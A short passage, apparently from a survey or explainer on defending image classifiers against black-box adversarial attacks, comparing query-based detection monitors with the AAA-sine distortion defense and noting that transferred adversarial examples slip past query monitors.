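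Fu and colleagues list two more query detectors from 2025, *Query Provenance Analysis* and *Mind the Gap*. The second examines how an attacker updates the image from one query to the next.

Distortion and monitoring could reinforce each other. Switching direction to beat AAA-sine raised the average number of queries in a successful attack from 115 to 2,946. At one detection for every 51 queries, a monitor would detect the attacker about 58 times instead of twice. This assumes that the monitor works as well as it did against the Boundary Attack and that the attacker needs the scores.

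A transferred adversarial example can succeed with a single query, so the monitor has no other queries to compare it with. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore proposed combining their monitor with ensemble adversarial training, which helps against transferred examples.
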